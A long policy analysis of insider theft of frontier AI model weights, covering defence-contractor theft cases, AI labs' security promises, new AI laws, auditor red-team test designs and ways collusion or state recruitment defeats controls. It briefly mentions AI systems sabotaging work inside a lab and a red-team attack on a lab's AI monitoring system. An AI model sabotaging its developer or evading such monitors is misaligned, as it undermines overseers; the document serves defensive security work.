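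Contractors can't adopt SL3's ban for most of their secrets, because people have to read documents to use them. Staff at an AI laboratory can do most of their work without reading the weights, so the laboratory can impose a stricter rule than a missile manufacturer can, at least for its most valuable file.

A laboratory could therefore meet all 110 requirements and still be an easy target, because anyone whose job includes opening the weight files could copy them without breaking the access rules.

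### The executive who sold exploits

Peter Williams, an Australian, ran Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. These tools, called exploits, use software flaws to break into phones and computers. Williams stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker.

The thefts ran from April 2022 to August 2025, according to *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia). The contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, of which Williams received $1.3 million. He pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. According to the Justice Department, he admitted costing his employer $35 million. In May the court ordered him to pay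 $10 million in restitution on top of an earlier $1.3 million, according to journalist Kim Zetter's newsletter, Zero Day.

Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network, one with no internet connection. In the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, prosecutors say he misused his own access to this network. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), which draws on the facts he admitted in court, adds that he copied the code to a portable hard drive at offices in Washington and Sydney. He then moved it to a personal computer, removed anything that identified him or the company, and sent it to the buyer.

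The same method would work for weights if the network allowed it. A portable hard drive that writes 100 MB a second would take

500,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes,

to copy the 500 GB version of Mistral Large 4. An air gap alone is therefore a poor defence against someone who works inside it. RAND's isolated network depends just as much on disabled ports and on guards who search for storage devices. It is unclear whether Trenchant's network lacked such restrictions or whether Williams had an exemption from them.

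Trenchant learned of the leak in October 2024, two and a half years after the first sale, because a foreign broker had one of its components. It then had Williams oversee the internal inquiry. The inquiry found no breach of the secure network, except that a former employee had improperly connected an air-gapped device to the internet. The company dismissed one of Williams's subordinates, and prosecutors said that Williams stood by while that person took the blame. In July 2025 he told the FBI that the most likely way to steal the code was to download it to a portable device. A month later agents confronted him with evidence that he had done this, and he confessed.

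An AI laboratory should decide in advance who will investigate if its executives or head of security are suspects, and that person should not report to any of them. The industrial security rule provides some independence by requiring contractors to report to the FBI and to tell staff about government hotlines they can use without fear of reprisal.

The case also weakens the argument that high pay protects a company from insider theft. Williams earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the years of the thefts, according to Zero Day. Prosecutors said he wanted a better lifestyle, while his lawyer and family spoke of depression and money troubles. His salary also made the extra income less conspicuous. He spent over $715,000 on luxury holidays, which would look less odd for a well-paid executive than for a junior engineer.

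Stolen weights would probably be harder to sell than exploits, which have an established market. One of his contracts, for $2 million, matched a price that the broker had advertised publicly, whereas no broker is known to advertise prices for stolen weights. The broker paid part of the money once it had confirmed that the code worked and the rest over time, which reduced the need for trust between an anonymous seller and a buyer. Payment in stages could work for weights too, since a buyer can test a model by running it.

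It is less clear how far the case counts against the government's rules. The FBI described Trenchant as a cleared contractor, but Williams's lawyer told the court that the tools were commercial products and not classified. If so, the requirement to monitor users of classified systems may not have applied to the network Williams stole from. Prosecutors said the software could have helped Russia get into millions of devices, but it may not have fully belonged to either of the government's categories.

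### Harold Martin's fifty terabytes

Harold Martin's case is a clearer failure to protect classified material. Martin held a Top Secret clearance and worked for at least seven contractors at several government agencies, including the NSA. From the late 1990s until his arrest in August 2016, he took secret documents and data home. Investigators seized about 50 TB of data, not all of it classified, and boxes of paper from his house and car. He pleaded guilty to keeping national defence information, and in 2019 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison.

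Prosecutors did not show that he had given any of it to anyone. His lawyers described him as a compulsive hoarder, a motive few companies would think to look for. He had passed the government's checks for about two decades, and an interview about money, ideology or foreign contacts might well have revealed nothing.

The volume matters most for AI companies. Spread evenly over 20 years, 50 TB is 2.5 TB a year. That is more than one 16-bit copy of Mistral Large 4 each year, and about 200 times what RAND's quota of 1 GB a month would allow. The real flow was surely uneven, and some of the data may have come from elsewhere. Still, the case shows that a person with a clearance can remove data on the scale of a frontier model from some of the world's most secretive organisations.

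Martin's thefts ended just before contractors were required to have insider threat programmes, and before continuous vetting became widespread, so his case can't be used to judge whether those measures work. The agencies he worked in had less excuse, because a presidential order had required monitoring on classified government networks since 2011.

His case also fits an old pattern. *NSTISSAM INFOSEC 1-99*, a US government memorandum on insiders, cites a 1994 commission which found that cleared people with authorised access were behind the great majority of past compromises. Clearances can still be useful, because the government gives its secrets only to cleared people, so they would commit most of the thefts even if vetting kept out nearly everyone who is dangerous. The finding also predates most large-scale hacking. But it does mean that a company can't treat vetting as a reason to relax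 its controls on copying.

### What AI companies could adopt

A laboratory could copy several of the contractors' duties at little cost. It could make one senior person responsible for insider threats, inspect its insider-threat programme every year, have its chief executive sign the result, and commit to reporting suspected espionage to the FBI. The second phase of CMMC was stopped by the complaint that small firms could not afford it. That complaint hardly applies to companies that spend billions of dollars on computing.

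Need-to-know is also easier to apply to weights than to most secrets. A laboratory can let its researchers discuss ideas freely while preventing nearly all of them from opening the weight files, whereas compartmentalising the ideas would clash with the open research culture of AI laboratories.

The clearance system is hard to apply to AI laboratories. The government grants clearances only for access to classified information, so a company can't obtain them just to learn more about its staff. A private background check draws on fewer records, and a laboratory that warns another employer about a former researcher lacks the legal protection that the industrial security rule gives to required reports.

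Citizenship is a further obstacle because, with rare exceptions, only US citizens can hold an American clearance, and AI laboratories recruit researchers from all over the world. A laboratory that restricted access to citizens would lose many of the people who build its models, and the restriction would not prevent theft by citizens. Williams was a foreigner who had worked for an allied intelligence agency, but Martin and Snowden were Americans with clearances.

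AI companies can only partly adopt the contractors' reliance on closed networks. A submarine designer can keep its plans on a network with no connection to the internet, but an AI company cannot fully isolate the copy of the weights that serves its customers. That copy needs output limits and restricted interfaces, which the contractors' rules hardly address.

Some AI laboratories are defence contractors, but the rules for contractors may not protect their model weights. CUI covers information that the government holds, or that a company creates or holds on its behalf, so a model that a laboratory trained for its own business would not normally qualify. The laboratory might have to apply all 110 requirements to the systems that hold Pentagon documents, but none to the server that holds the weights. A customer or regulator told that a laboratory complies with SP 800-171 should therefore ask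 which systems that covers.

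## What AI laboratories promise, and who checks

The rules for defence contractors seldom apply to a model that a laboratory trained for its own business, so the security of frontier weights depends mostly on what each developer chooses to do. Outsiders have to judge how far to rely on what the companies tell them. A promise describes which attackers a company means to stop, a reported control is a measure the company says it uses, and a tested control is one that somebody has seriously tried to defeat. Companies have made many promises, and Anthropic has also reported many of its controls, but there are almost no published results of tests by someone with an employee's access to the weights.

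### What six companies have promised

Large developers usually state their promises in a safety framework, which ties precautions to how dangerous a model's abilities are. They revise these documents often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July 2026. The other texts in the table date from 2025, and the companies may have changed them since.

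| Company | Framework | What it promises about insiders | Relation to RAND's levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Keeps existing protections, which exclude staff who can get access to systems that process the weights | Recommends SL4 to the whole industry for the most dangerous abilities |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Lists controls such as minimal access rights and independent audits | Uses its own standard |
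| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Depends on the RAND level that applies | SL2 to SL4, depending on the ability |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Limits the riskiest models to a small group of staff | Uses its own wording |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Aims to stop a motivated attacker without state backing | Uses its own wording |
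| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Aims to stop most cybercrime groups and insider threats for high-risk models | Close to RAND's description of OC3 |

A promise that names a RAND level is easier to check, but how much it protects depends on the level. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework paired SL3 with models that could greatly speed up AI research, and only SL2 with models that could help someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. SL2 isn't designed to stop insiders. Google could therefore have kept its promise even if many of its staff could copy the weights of a model it considered dangerous in biology. Its actual security may well have been better than the promise required.

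Microsoft's wording is the most direct on this point because, like RAND's, it puts insiders next to cybercriminals. xAI's phrase is harder to interpret. It could cover an employee, who has no state backing and may be highly motivated, but it could equally mean hackers.

### The employees that ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic has published enough for readers to compare what it promises with what it does. Its central standard is AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, which combines measures against misuse of a model with measures against theft of its weights. The company activated it on 22 May 2025 for Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is easily confused with RAND's SL3, but the two standards differ in how they treat insiders.

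Under the security part of ASL-3, Anthropic promises to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal model weights. Its report on activating ASL-3 reproduces the full text. The attackers in scope include criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees". ASL-3 covers only "basic" insiders, defined in a footnote as employees with no permanent or temporary access to systems that process the weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have permanent access or can request temporary access.

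"Sophisticated" thus describes a person's access, not their skill. A researcher who works on the weights every day is a sophisticated insider even if they have never hacked anything, while an expert hacker in the marketing department would be a basic one. Read literally, the word "request" widens the exception further, to everyone entitled to ask for access, including people who have never asked.

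Anthropic broadened the footnote on 14 May 2025, eight days before the activation. The earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" on its page of policy updates, but it was a large change for the lone-insider threat because the promise no longer covered the most dangerous employees.

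The policy's changelog gives Anthropic's reasons. The company thought the danger in biology came from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model. It considered a jailbreak, which gets a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, more likely to cause that than a theft, and it thought the few employees able to steal the weights added little to the risk. The other danger ASL-3 addressed was an AI system sabotaging work inside the company, which generally doesn't involve stealing weights.

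The argument about biology is reasonable if an employee sells a copy of the weights to one careful buyer, but it fails if the employee publishes them. Publication gives everyone the model without its safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic was worried about, and a developer can't undo it the way it can fix a jailbreak. The argument must therefore depend on such employees being rare, and Anthropic gave no estimate of how rare they are.

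Critics also objected to the timing. A company that found it could not meet a standard might well narrow it just before it took effect. But an honest review of the threat could also have finished in the final week, so the timing isn't evidence that Anthropic narrowed the standard because it couldn't meet it. Nobody outside the company could check which explanation was true.

Anthropic had first said that this protection was not necessary. In its Risk Report of February 2026, it gave a different reason, putting sophisticated insiders and advanced state attackers out of scope because stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both reasons could be true, but it is much more useful to an outsider to know that the company lacks the protection. RAND's example of an OC3 insider is a senior member of the research team, so a company that cannot yet claim to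 stop such a person is not at SL3.

In its next Risk Report, from August 2026, Anthropic repeated the exclusion and added that no frontier developer currently met the higher bar, according to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This seems to conflict with the judgement in *Closing the AI Security Gap* that the frontier companies are broadly at SL3. But the higher bar covers both insiders and state attackers, so another company could in principle stop its own researchers from stealing weights and still not meet it.

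### The controls Anthropic reports

For the activation, Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls and described a few of them in detail. It presented the limits on outgoing data as experimental and "preliminary", and expected to lower them over time until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before someone noticed. To build the limits, the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which had already helped it detect attacks. It thought it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

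Under two-party approval, an employee who needs access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic says this makes a thief who takes over one account less likely to reach the weights. It protects less against the account's owner, who can cite a real project as the reason for access.

The company had published a non-binding plan for ASL-3 in October 2024, before it settled on the final controls. The table compares that plan and the later reports with the SL3 measures that matter most for defending against employees.

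| SL3 measure | Plan of October 2024 | Reported since |
|---|---|---|
| Software that stops staff from reading the weights | Research tools "without direct access to model weights" | Not among the ten notable controls of February 2026 |
| Two-person approval | For access to the weights, plus code review | Second person approves access; some code changes get additional review |
| Limits on outgoing data | Not in the plan | Preliminary limits in May 2025; clusters block outgoing traffic by default in 2026 |
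| Insider threat programme | Training and incentives to report risks | AI analysis of insiders' behaviour, planned for January 2027 |
| Decoys | Fake model weights | Honeypots |
| Attack tests with an employee's access | Simulated insider attacks | Red teams and penetration tests, without published results for insiders |
| Security team of at least 5% of staff | Not in the plan | 5.2% in May 2025, counting "security-adjacent" roles |

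Anthropic wrote that its list was incomplete, so a control with a gap in the last column may still exist. But the first row is important because SL3 depends heavily on that control. Anthropic planned tools of this kind in 2024 and has since described a system that grants people temporary access on request.

The ten controls in the February 2026 Risk Report show a similar emphasis. Only company-approved devices can connect to systems with weights, only approved programs run on staff computers, privileged users have to log in again every hour, and the system refuses sensitive operations from unfamiliar networks. These controls work well against someone with a stolen password, but a researcher at her own desk, with her work laptop and key, would satisfy all of them. The limits on outgoing data, the ban on writing weights to storage outside the protected area, the monitoring and, to some extent,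 the requirement for a second person's approval could still hinder her. Anthropic claims only that the data limits make a large theft "more time-consuming and detectable".

In April 2026 the company began a much larger effort, after concluding that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. It also cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. The access and traffic changes would help a great deal against a lone insider. They also suggest that, for most of a year after the activation, more accounts had standing access than needed it, and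 at least some clusters allowed outgoing traffic unless a rule blocked it.

An incident in the same month is rare evidence of how quickly the company notices misuse. Contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key that let them query unreleased models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks, until someone outside the company sent a tip. Anthropic then closed it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, and the contractors were working through a supplier's platform, which was presumably less closely watched than the servers that hold the weights. Even so, responding to a tip within 90 minutes is of little use if the misuse began weeks earlier.

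### The dispute over cloud companies

Anthropic runs its models in other companies' data centres, including Amazon's and Google's. In November 2025 *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that this breached Anthropic's own policy.

The argument is that a company's weights are at most as secure as the computers they run on. Cloud companies control those computers, and several of them compete with Anthropic in AI. Under ASL-3, Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at these companies. With an executive's support, such a team could get physical access to the machines and probably extract the weights. If so, Anthropic promised something it could not deliver.

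The critic thought such a theft unlikely. In the discussion that followed, he estimated a chance of around 6% that Microsoft, Google or Amazon would consider it worth the risk within a year. But he argued that the ASL-3 commitment covers protection against a class of attacker, whether or not anyone in that class is planning an attack.

An Anthropic employee replied that "insiders" could reasonably include partner company staff with authorised access to the weights, so the May 2025 exception applied to them too. He thought that at current capability levels the main danger came from individuals and small terrorist groups, and that theft by a cloud provider added little to that danger. He said the exception did not cover partner staff who could reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights, and his impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them. He added that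 this was not his decision and that he would press for clearer wording.

Another participant defended the cloud companies' technology. Amazon's own staff, for example, cannot log in to its servers and read a customer's data, and an outside security firm had examined that claim and found no gaps. The critic answered that this protection did not extend to someone with unlimited physical access to the hardware. The draft SL5 standard partly supports him, as it found that commercial protections for AI chips were not designed to resist physical attacks.

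The charge is plausible but unproven, because it depends on how hard a physical attack on these particular servers would be, and nobody in the exchange had tried one. The employee's reply also has a drawback, since counting people at partner companies as insiders would enlarge the exception. The critic estimated that on the broadest reading it covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he had expected 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access. At the assumed rate of one attempted theft per 10,000 people a year, the chance of at least one attempt in a year is 22% for 2,500 people and about 0.7% for 75.

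For Anthropic's own researchers, the dispute changes nothing. On either reading they are outside the promise.

### Weaker promises and a dated plan

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while the others continued.

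The policy's strongest language on insiders is now in its recommendations rather than in the company's own plans. Once AI systems can do the work of a company's whole research staff, or speed up progress dramatically, the policy recommends that even malicious employees "with maximal levels of access", including the chief executive, should not be able to cause catastrophic harm with those systems. It also recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, which would have to stop employees backed by a state as well as those acting alone. The company aspires to this standard but states that it cannot commit to it unilaterally. For present models, it plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections.

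In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, the Substack writer thezvi objected that ASL-3 was no longer enough. The August report had disclosed a further model, called Model 2, and he thought the theft of that model would be extremely bad.

Anthropic sets out its more concrete intentions in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it may revise. As of October 2026, it aimed to keep central records of all its critical development work by 1 January 2027 and to have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders. By 1 July 2027 it wanted to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements. It had prototyped its main research work under extreme security, mostly to measure how much this would reduce productivity, and had left the matching physical security for later. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, although in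 May it had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

These dates are uncomfortably close to when Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of top research teams, which is as soon as early 2027. Its policy would recommend SL4 at that point, but the broad security improvements are due months later.

### What a thief risks in court

The law offers some protection where a company's own controls fall short. In the United States, an employee who steals a trade secret faces up to ten years in prison on each count. Economic espionage carries up to fifteen years and a fine of up to $5 million, but prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The judge in Linwei Ding's case found the proof of this insufficient. Ding could in theory have received 70 years on the seven remaining trade-secret counts, and was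 sentenced to just under one year.

A trade-secret prosecution for stolen weights would face two difficulties. Weights count as a trade secret only if their owner took reasonable measures to keep them secret, so a company that let hundreds of people copy a model freely would give the defence an argument. Prosecutors must also show that the thief intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically. This is easy to show if an employee takes a model to a rival but less obvious if they post it online out of principle, though prosecutors could argue that everyone who downloads a valuable model benefits.

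The main federal law against hacking may not cover the most dangerous insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people do not break it merely by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. A researcher with permission to open the weight files might therefore commit no hacking offence by copying them. If the company forbids direct reading and enforces this in software, as SL3 requires, theft becomes harder, and a researcher who gets round the restriction is in a much weaker legal position.

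Companies can also sue under federal law, which lets the owner of a trade secret seek damages and a court order to stop its use. These remedies help against a competitor but are nearly useless against someone who uploads the weights anonymously. The same law protects employees who disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime, which gives a worried employee a legal way to share documents about safety.

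### What the new AI laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other topics, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no minimum standard for this protection, so a company with poor security can comply by describing it accurately. But published promises have some legal force, because the law forbids materially false statements about whether a company follows its framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic addresses the California requirements in separate compliance documents, so its Responsible Scaling Policy may not be the document to which these rules apply.

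SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A laboratory that found a copy on an employee's home computer would therefore not have to report it under that category, and the theft could stay out of both official records and the press.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. That deadline applies only to thefts that meet the law's definition of an incident.

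The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is much more specific. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories have to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders. The suggested measures, which resemble parts of SL3, include a register of every place that holds the weights, strict limits on the people and software with access, background checks, and independent security reviews. Signatories must also report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days, even if no one has been harmed. The code therefore covers harmless thefts that SB 53 misses, though the report goes to a regulator and not to the public. In 2025, Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

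None of this forces a company to let an outsider test its defences, though an Illinois law of July 2026 comes closest. It is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much these audits reveal about insiders will depend on the standard the auditors apply. If they check only whether a developer follows its own framework, a developer whose framework excludes employees with access to the weights could pass without anyone examining those employees.

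The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Microsoft is not among the six. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before it is settled what the auditors should check. The accord could matter more for insider theft than any of the state laws if the standards cover access to the weights and the auditors are allowed to test it.

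### How an auditor could test a claim of SL3

Existing security certificates do not show whether a lone insider could steal a model's weights. Anthropic, for instance, has reported a SOC 2 Type 2 attestation and an ISO 27001 certificate. For SOC 2 Type 2, an accountant checks whether the controls a company chose worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 certifies that the company has an organised system for managing security. Both are worth having, but a company could earn both even if fifty researchers could copy its best model.

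An auditor checking whether a laboratory was at SL3 could begin by comparing the company's list of copies of the weights with an independent search of its storage systems for files large enough to be weights. Any copy missing from the list would itself be an audit finding. The auditor would then count everyone who could have obtained access during the year, including people who hold emergency keys and those who can grant permissions to others. A sample of past approvals would show whether the second person considers each request, since two colleagues who always approve each other's requests within ten seconds provide little check.

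Paper records can't show what a determined employee could do, which is why RAND's SL3 calls for an elite outside team with employee credentials and the system's code. Such a test might work as follows:

1. The company creates a file of random numbers, as large as a realistic compressed copy of the weights, and gives it the same protection as the real ones. If the testers succeed, nothing valuable leaks.
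2. A tester receives a researcher's account, laptop and building pass, along with a plausible project. Only a few executives know about the exercise.
3. The tester tries to get the file out of the company by any safe method. The auditor records how much leaves and how long the security team takes to notice and stop it.
4. The team repeats the test with one layer of defence switched off, then with the other, because each layer at SL3 has to hold alone.
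5. Other testers start as an administrator, as a cleaner with a pass to the server rooms, and as someone who left the company last week.

A single success is strong evidence against the claim, but failures prove less than one might hope. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, then

chance that *n* attempts all fail = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each red-team attempt had a 20% chance of success, three attempts would all fail 51% of the time. The chance that every attempt fails drops below 5% only after 14 attempts, or after 59 if each has a 5% chance of success. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but attempts by one team are not, because the testers share the same skills and blind spots. A report that a red team "did not succeed" therefore means little unless it also gives the number of attempts, the access the testers had and the time they spent.

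Duration is the hardest part of a theft to reproduce, because a test usually lasts weeks, whereas Ding uploaded files for about a year. For slow thefts, the auditor instead has to divide the most data that one account can send out in a year by the size of a usable copy. The auditor should measure that maximum by sending data, because a limit in a policy document may have exceptions. In its 2025 report, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do, and the same is probably true of every large company.

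Red teams can assess the technical controls much better than the insider threat programme, because a test cannot reproduce a real insider's motive. A hired tester has no grievance that colleagues might notice and no debts for a background check to find. Red teams also add risk, because each tester with a researcher's access is one more insider.

In a similar test, according to ai.rud.is, an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the system that monitors how AI models behave inside Anthropic. The tester found several new weaknesses, and the company has fixed some of them. That system does not guard the weights, but the exercise shows that a frontier laboratory can let an outsider attack its internal defences and then publish the general result.

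### What stays secret

Anthropic has not published the facts that would matter most: its limit on outgoing data, the number of people who can obtain access to the weights, and the results of an insider test. The August 2026 Risk Report lists the same kinds of control as the February one, but ai.rud.is points out that the company removed caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version and did not identify which six. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the caveats apply to the data limits or two-party approval.

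Publishing caveats about a laboratory's defences could help a thief, but withholding them from the public does little to stop insiders, many of whom already know the weaknesses. Since July 2026, Anthropic has promised to share its full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and lightly redacted versions with all regular staff. This helps accountability because staff can object if the public version is misleading. However, the people best placed to steal the weights may then know far more about the defences than any regulator does.

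Outside reviewers can partly make up for what the public does not know. Under the policy, a reviewer of a Risk Report would see a version without the redactions made for safety or commercial reasons, and would publish an opinion on the report, including whether the redactions were justified. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on private material from the company and found that this section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

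But that review concerned AI research, and the policy requires a full review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that can automate such research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for one at other times. Reviewers must have experience evaluating dangerous abilities in AI models, which is a different skill from breaking into a computer network. The policy lets several reviewers divide a report, so Anthropic could give the part on weight security to security specialists.

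Companies could also publish more without helping a thief. They could disclose how many people have each level of access, or report the results of independent tests, for example that a team with a researcher's account made twenty attempts over three months and no attempt extracted more than 1% of a usable copy. They could also report a successful attack once they had fixed the weakness. The auditors due under the White House accord will be able to confirm such figures, but a regulator or customer will learn them only if the standards due in January require companies to publish them.

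## Collusion, recruitment by states, and AI agents

The insider in RAND's OC3 category has a lot of access but few other resources. An accomplice, a foreign government or an AI system can supply those resources, so controls that would stop an employee acting alone may fail.

### When two employees work together

None of RAND's 38 attack vectors is specifically about two employees stealing the weights together, so the table is inferred from how each control works.

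| Control | Against two cooperating employees |
|---|---|
| Two-person approval of a code change | Fails if they can approve each other's requests |
| Approval of a full copy by several people, including a senior executive | Holds unless they include the executive and enough of the other approvers |
| Monthly output quota for each account | Lets out twice as much |
| Limit on the total data leaving the system | Holds |
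| Two layers of defence with separate administrators | Fails if they administer one layer each |
| Logs that nobody can edit | Hold, but only record the theft |
| Reports from colleagues | Weaker, because the likeliest witness may be the accomplice |

Per-person quotas weaken gradually as more people join. At 1 GB a month each, two researchers would need about two and a half years to take out a 62.5 GB copy of the weights, and ten would need about six months. If the limit applied to everyone's combined total instead, adding accomplices would not speed up the theft.

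Two-person approval offers no protection if both people collude. If two colluding engineers approve a function that exports the weights, the security team's separate review is the only check left before the function goes live. A laboratory can make collusion harder by having software pick the approver at random. If one of 20 qualified approvers is an accomplice, a request has a 5% chance of reaching that person. However, a randomly chosen reviewer may understand the work less well than a teammate would.

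Collusion looks very unlikely if employees make up their minds independently. Suppose that 100 people have access and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being willing to steal in a given year. They form 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs, so the expected number of pairs in which both are willing is

4,950 × (1 ÷ 10,000)² ≈ 0.00005 a year, or one pair in about 20,000 years.

The chance that at least one person is willing to steal the weights is about 1% a year. But a thief can try to persuade a friend instead of waiting for a second willing person to appear. If that works 5% of the time, the risk of collusion rises to about 0.05% a year, ten times the first estimate. The other 95% of the time, an honest colleague learns of the plan. A simple way to report such approaches is therefore one of the few defences that become more effective when a thief looks for help.

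Approval rules offer much less protection if the company's leaders are involved. RAND describes attackers who pay executives for secret access, and investors who promote a partnership that gives an outsider legitimate access. In the second case, the leaders may not realise they are helping anyone steal. Such schemes usually take more money and patience than a criminal group has, though a state may have enough of both.

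### Employees whom a state recruits or places

An employee working for a state has an insider's access and can draw on the resources of an OC4 operation, with a budget of up to $10 million, or an OC5 operation, with up to $1 billion. RAND scores ways of gaining an insider from 1 (a chance of success of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), and the scores suggest which ways depend most on those resources.

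| Attack vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Organisational leverage, such as an investor's influence | 1 | 3 | 5 |

A criminal group can bribe or threaten an employee about as well as an ordinary state operation can, but states are much better at getting their own people hired. Training an agent is expensive, but RAND notes that many employers look for similar things in a candidate, so a state can use someone it trained long before it chose the target. RAND's examples include two people who spied for the Soviet Union: Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer, and Marcus Klingberg, who passed on secrets from an Israeli biological research institute.

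These are government cases, and the evidence about companies is thinner. Jaros and colleagues found little sign of placement in their Defense Department cases, but their study covers people who were caught, and a well-trained agent is less likely to be among them.

A state can also recruit someone who already works at the laboratory. According to RAND, recruiters can hide who they are and adapt their story to the employee's beliefs, rather than asking openly and risking a refusal. An employee who thinks the company is too secretive might hear from someone posing as a campaigner for openness, and one who thinks AI is advancing too fast might hear from a group that claims to be slowing it down. Either employee could hand over the weights in the belief that they were serving their own cause.

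Recruiters can also create their own means of blackmail. They persuade an employee to do something minor, such as copying one file, and then threaten to report it unless the employee does more.

A state can sometimes exploit employees who have not agreed to help it. RAND warns that attackers may disrupt an important service in the hope that staff, hurrying to fix it, will connect an isolated system to an outside network. Such connections also happen by accident. One expert told RAND that they occurred about 300 times a year on classified networks that test for them. Isolating a network therefore gives weaker protection against a capable organisation that is ready to exploit such mistakes.

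### Whether a defender can tell who is behind a theft

A recruited employee can look the same in a company's logs as one acting alone, because both use their own accounts. Foreign payments or secret meetings might reveal a recruiter, but an employer sees little of its staff's private lives. An interview won't expose an employee who has been deceived about whom the recruiter works for, because they will sincerely deny working for a foreign government.

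Even investigators with legal powers struggle to establish an insider's links to a state. Prosecutors could not convince the judge that Linwei Ding had meant to benefit a foreign government, and it is still unclear whether any state was involved in the alleged bugging at OpenAI.

Until May 2025, Anthropic's policy covered lone insiders but excluded state-backed ones. A security team doesn't know which insiders have state backing, so it can't apply such a policy to particular people. The policy makes sense only as a statement of how much outside help a thief can have before the company no longer expects to prevent the theft.

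Such a policy can leave out much of the danger. Suppose that a laboratory's controls stop 90% of lone insiders and 40% of state-backed ones, and that a quarter of all attempts have a state behind them. The shares of all attempts that succeed are

lone insiders: 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.075, or 7.5%

state-backed insiders: 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15, or 15%.

Two-thirds of the successful thefts would then come from the excluded group. The percentages are invented, and the true share is hard to estimate. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

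Some controls, such as a cable with limited data capacity, work about equally well whether the thief is a spy or an angry researcher. Software controls are less dependable against a state, which may know of flaws that the laboratory hasn't found. State backing also removes some of the problems a lone thief would face after the theft, since the state already wants the model and has the computers to run it. It may even offer the thief a safe country to live in, which weakens the threat of prison.

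### What AI agents add to an employee's abilities

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, for example by running commands and using other software. In 2024, RAND assumed that an insider would have far less expertise than a team of ten security professionals. An employee with capable agents could have much of that team's skill and an insider's access. On RAND's scale, that combination appears only at OC4 and above, so a laboratory at SL3 may be unprepared for it even if no state is involved.

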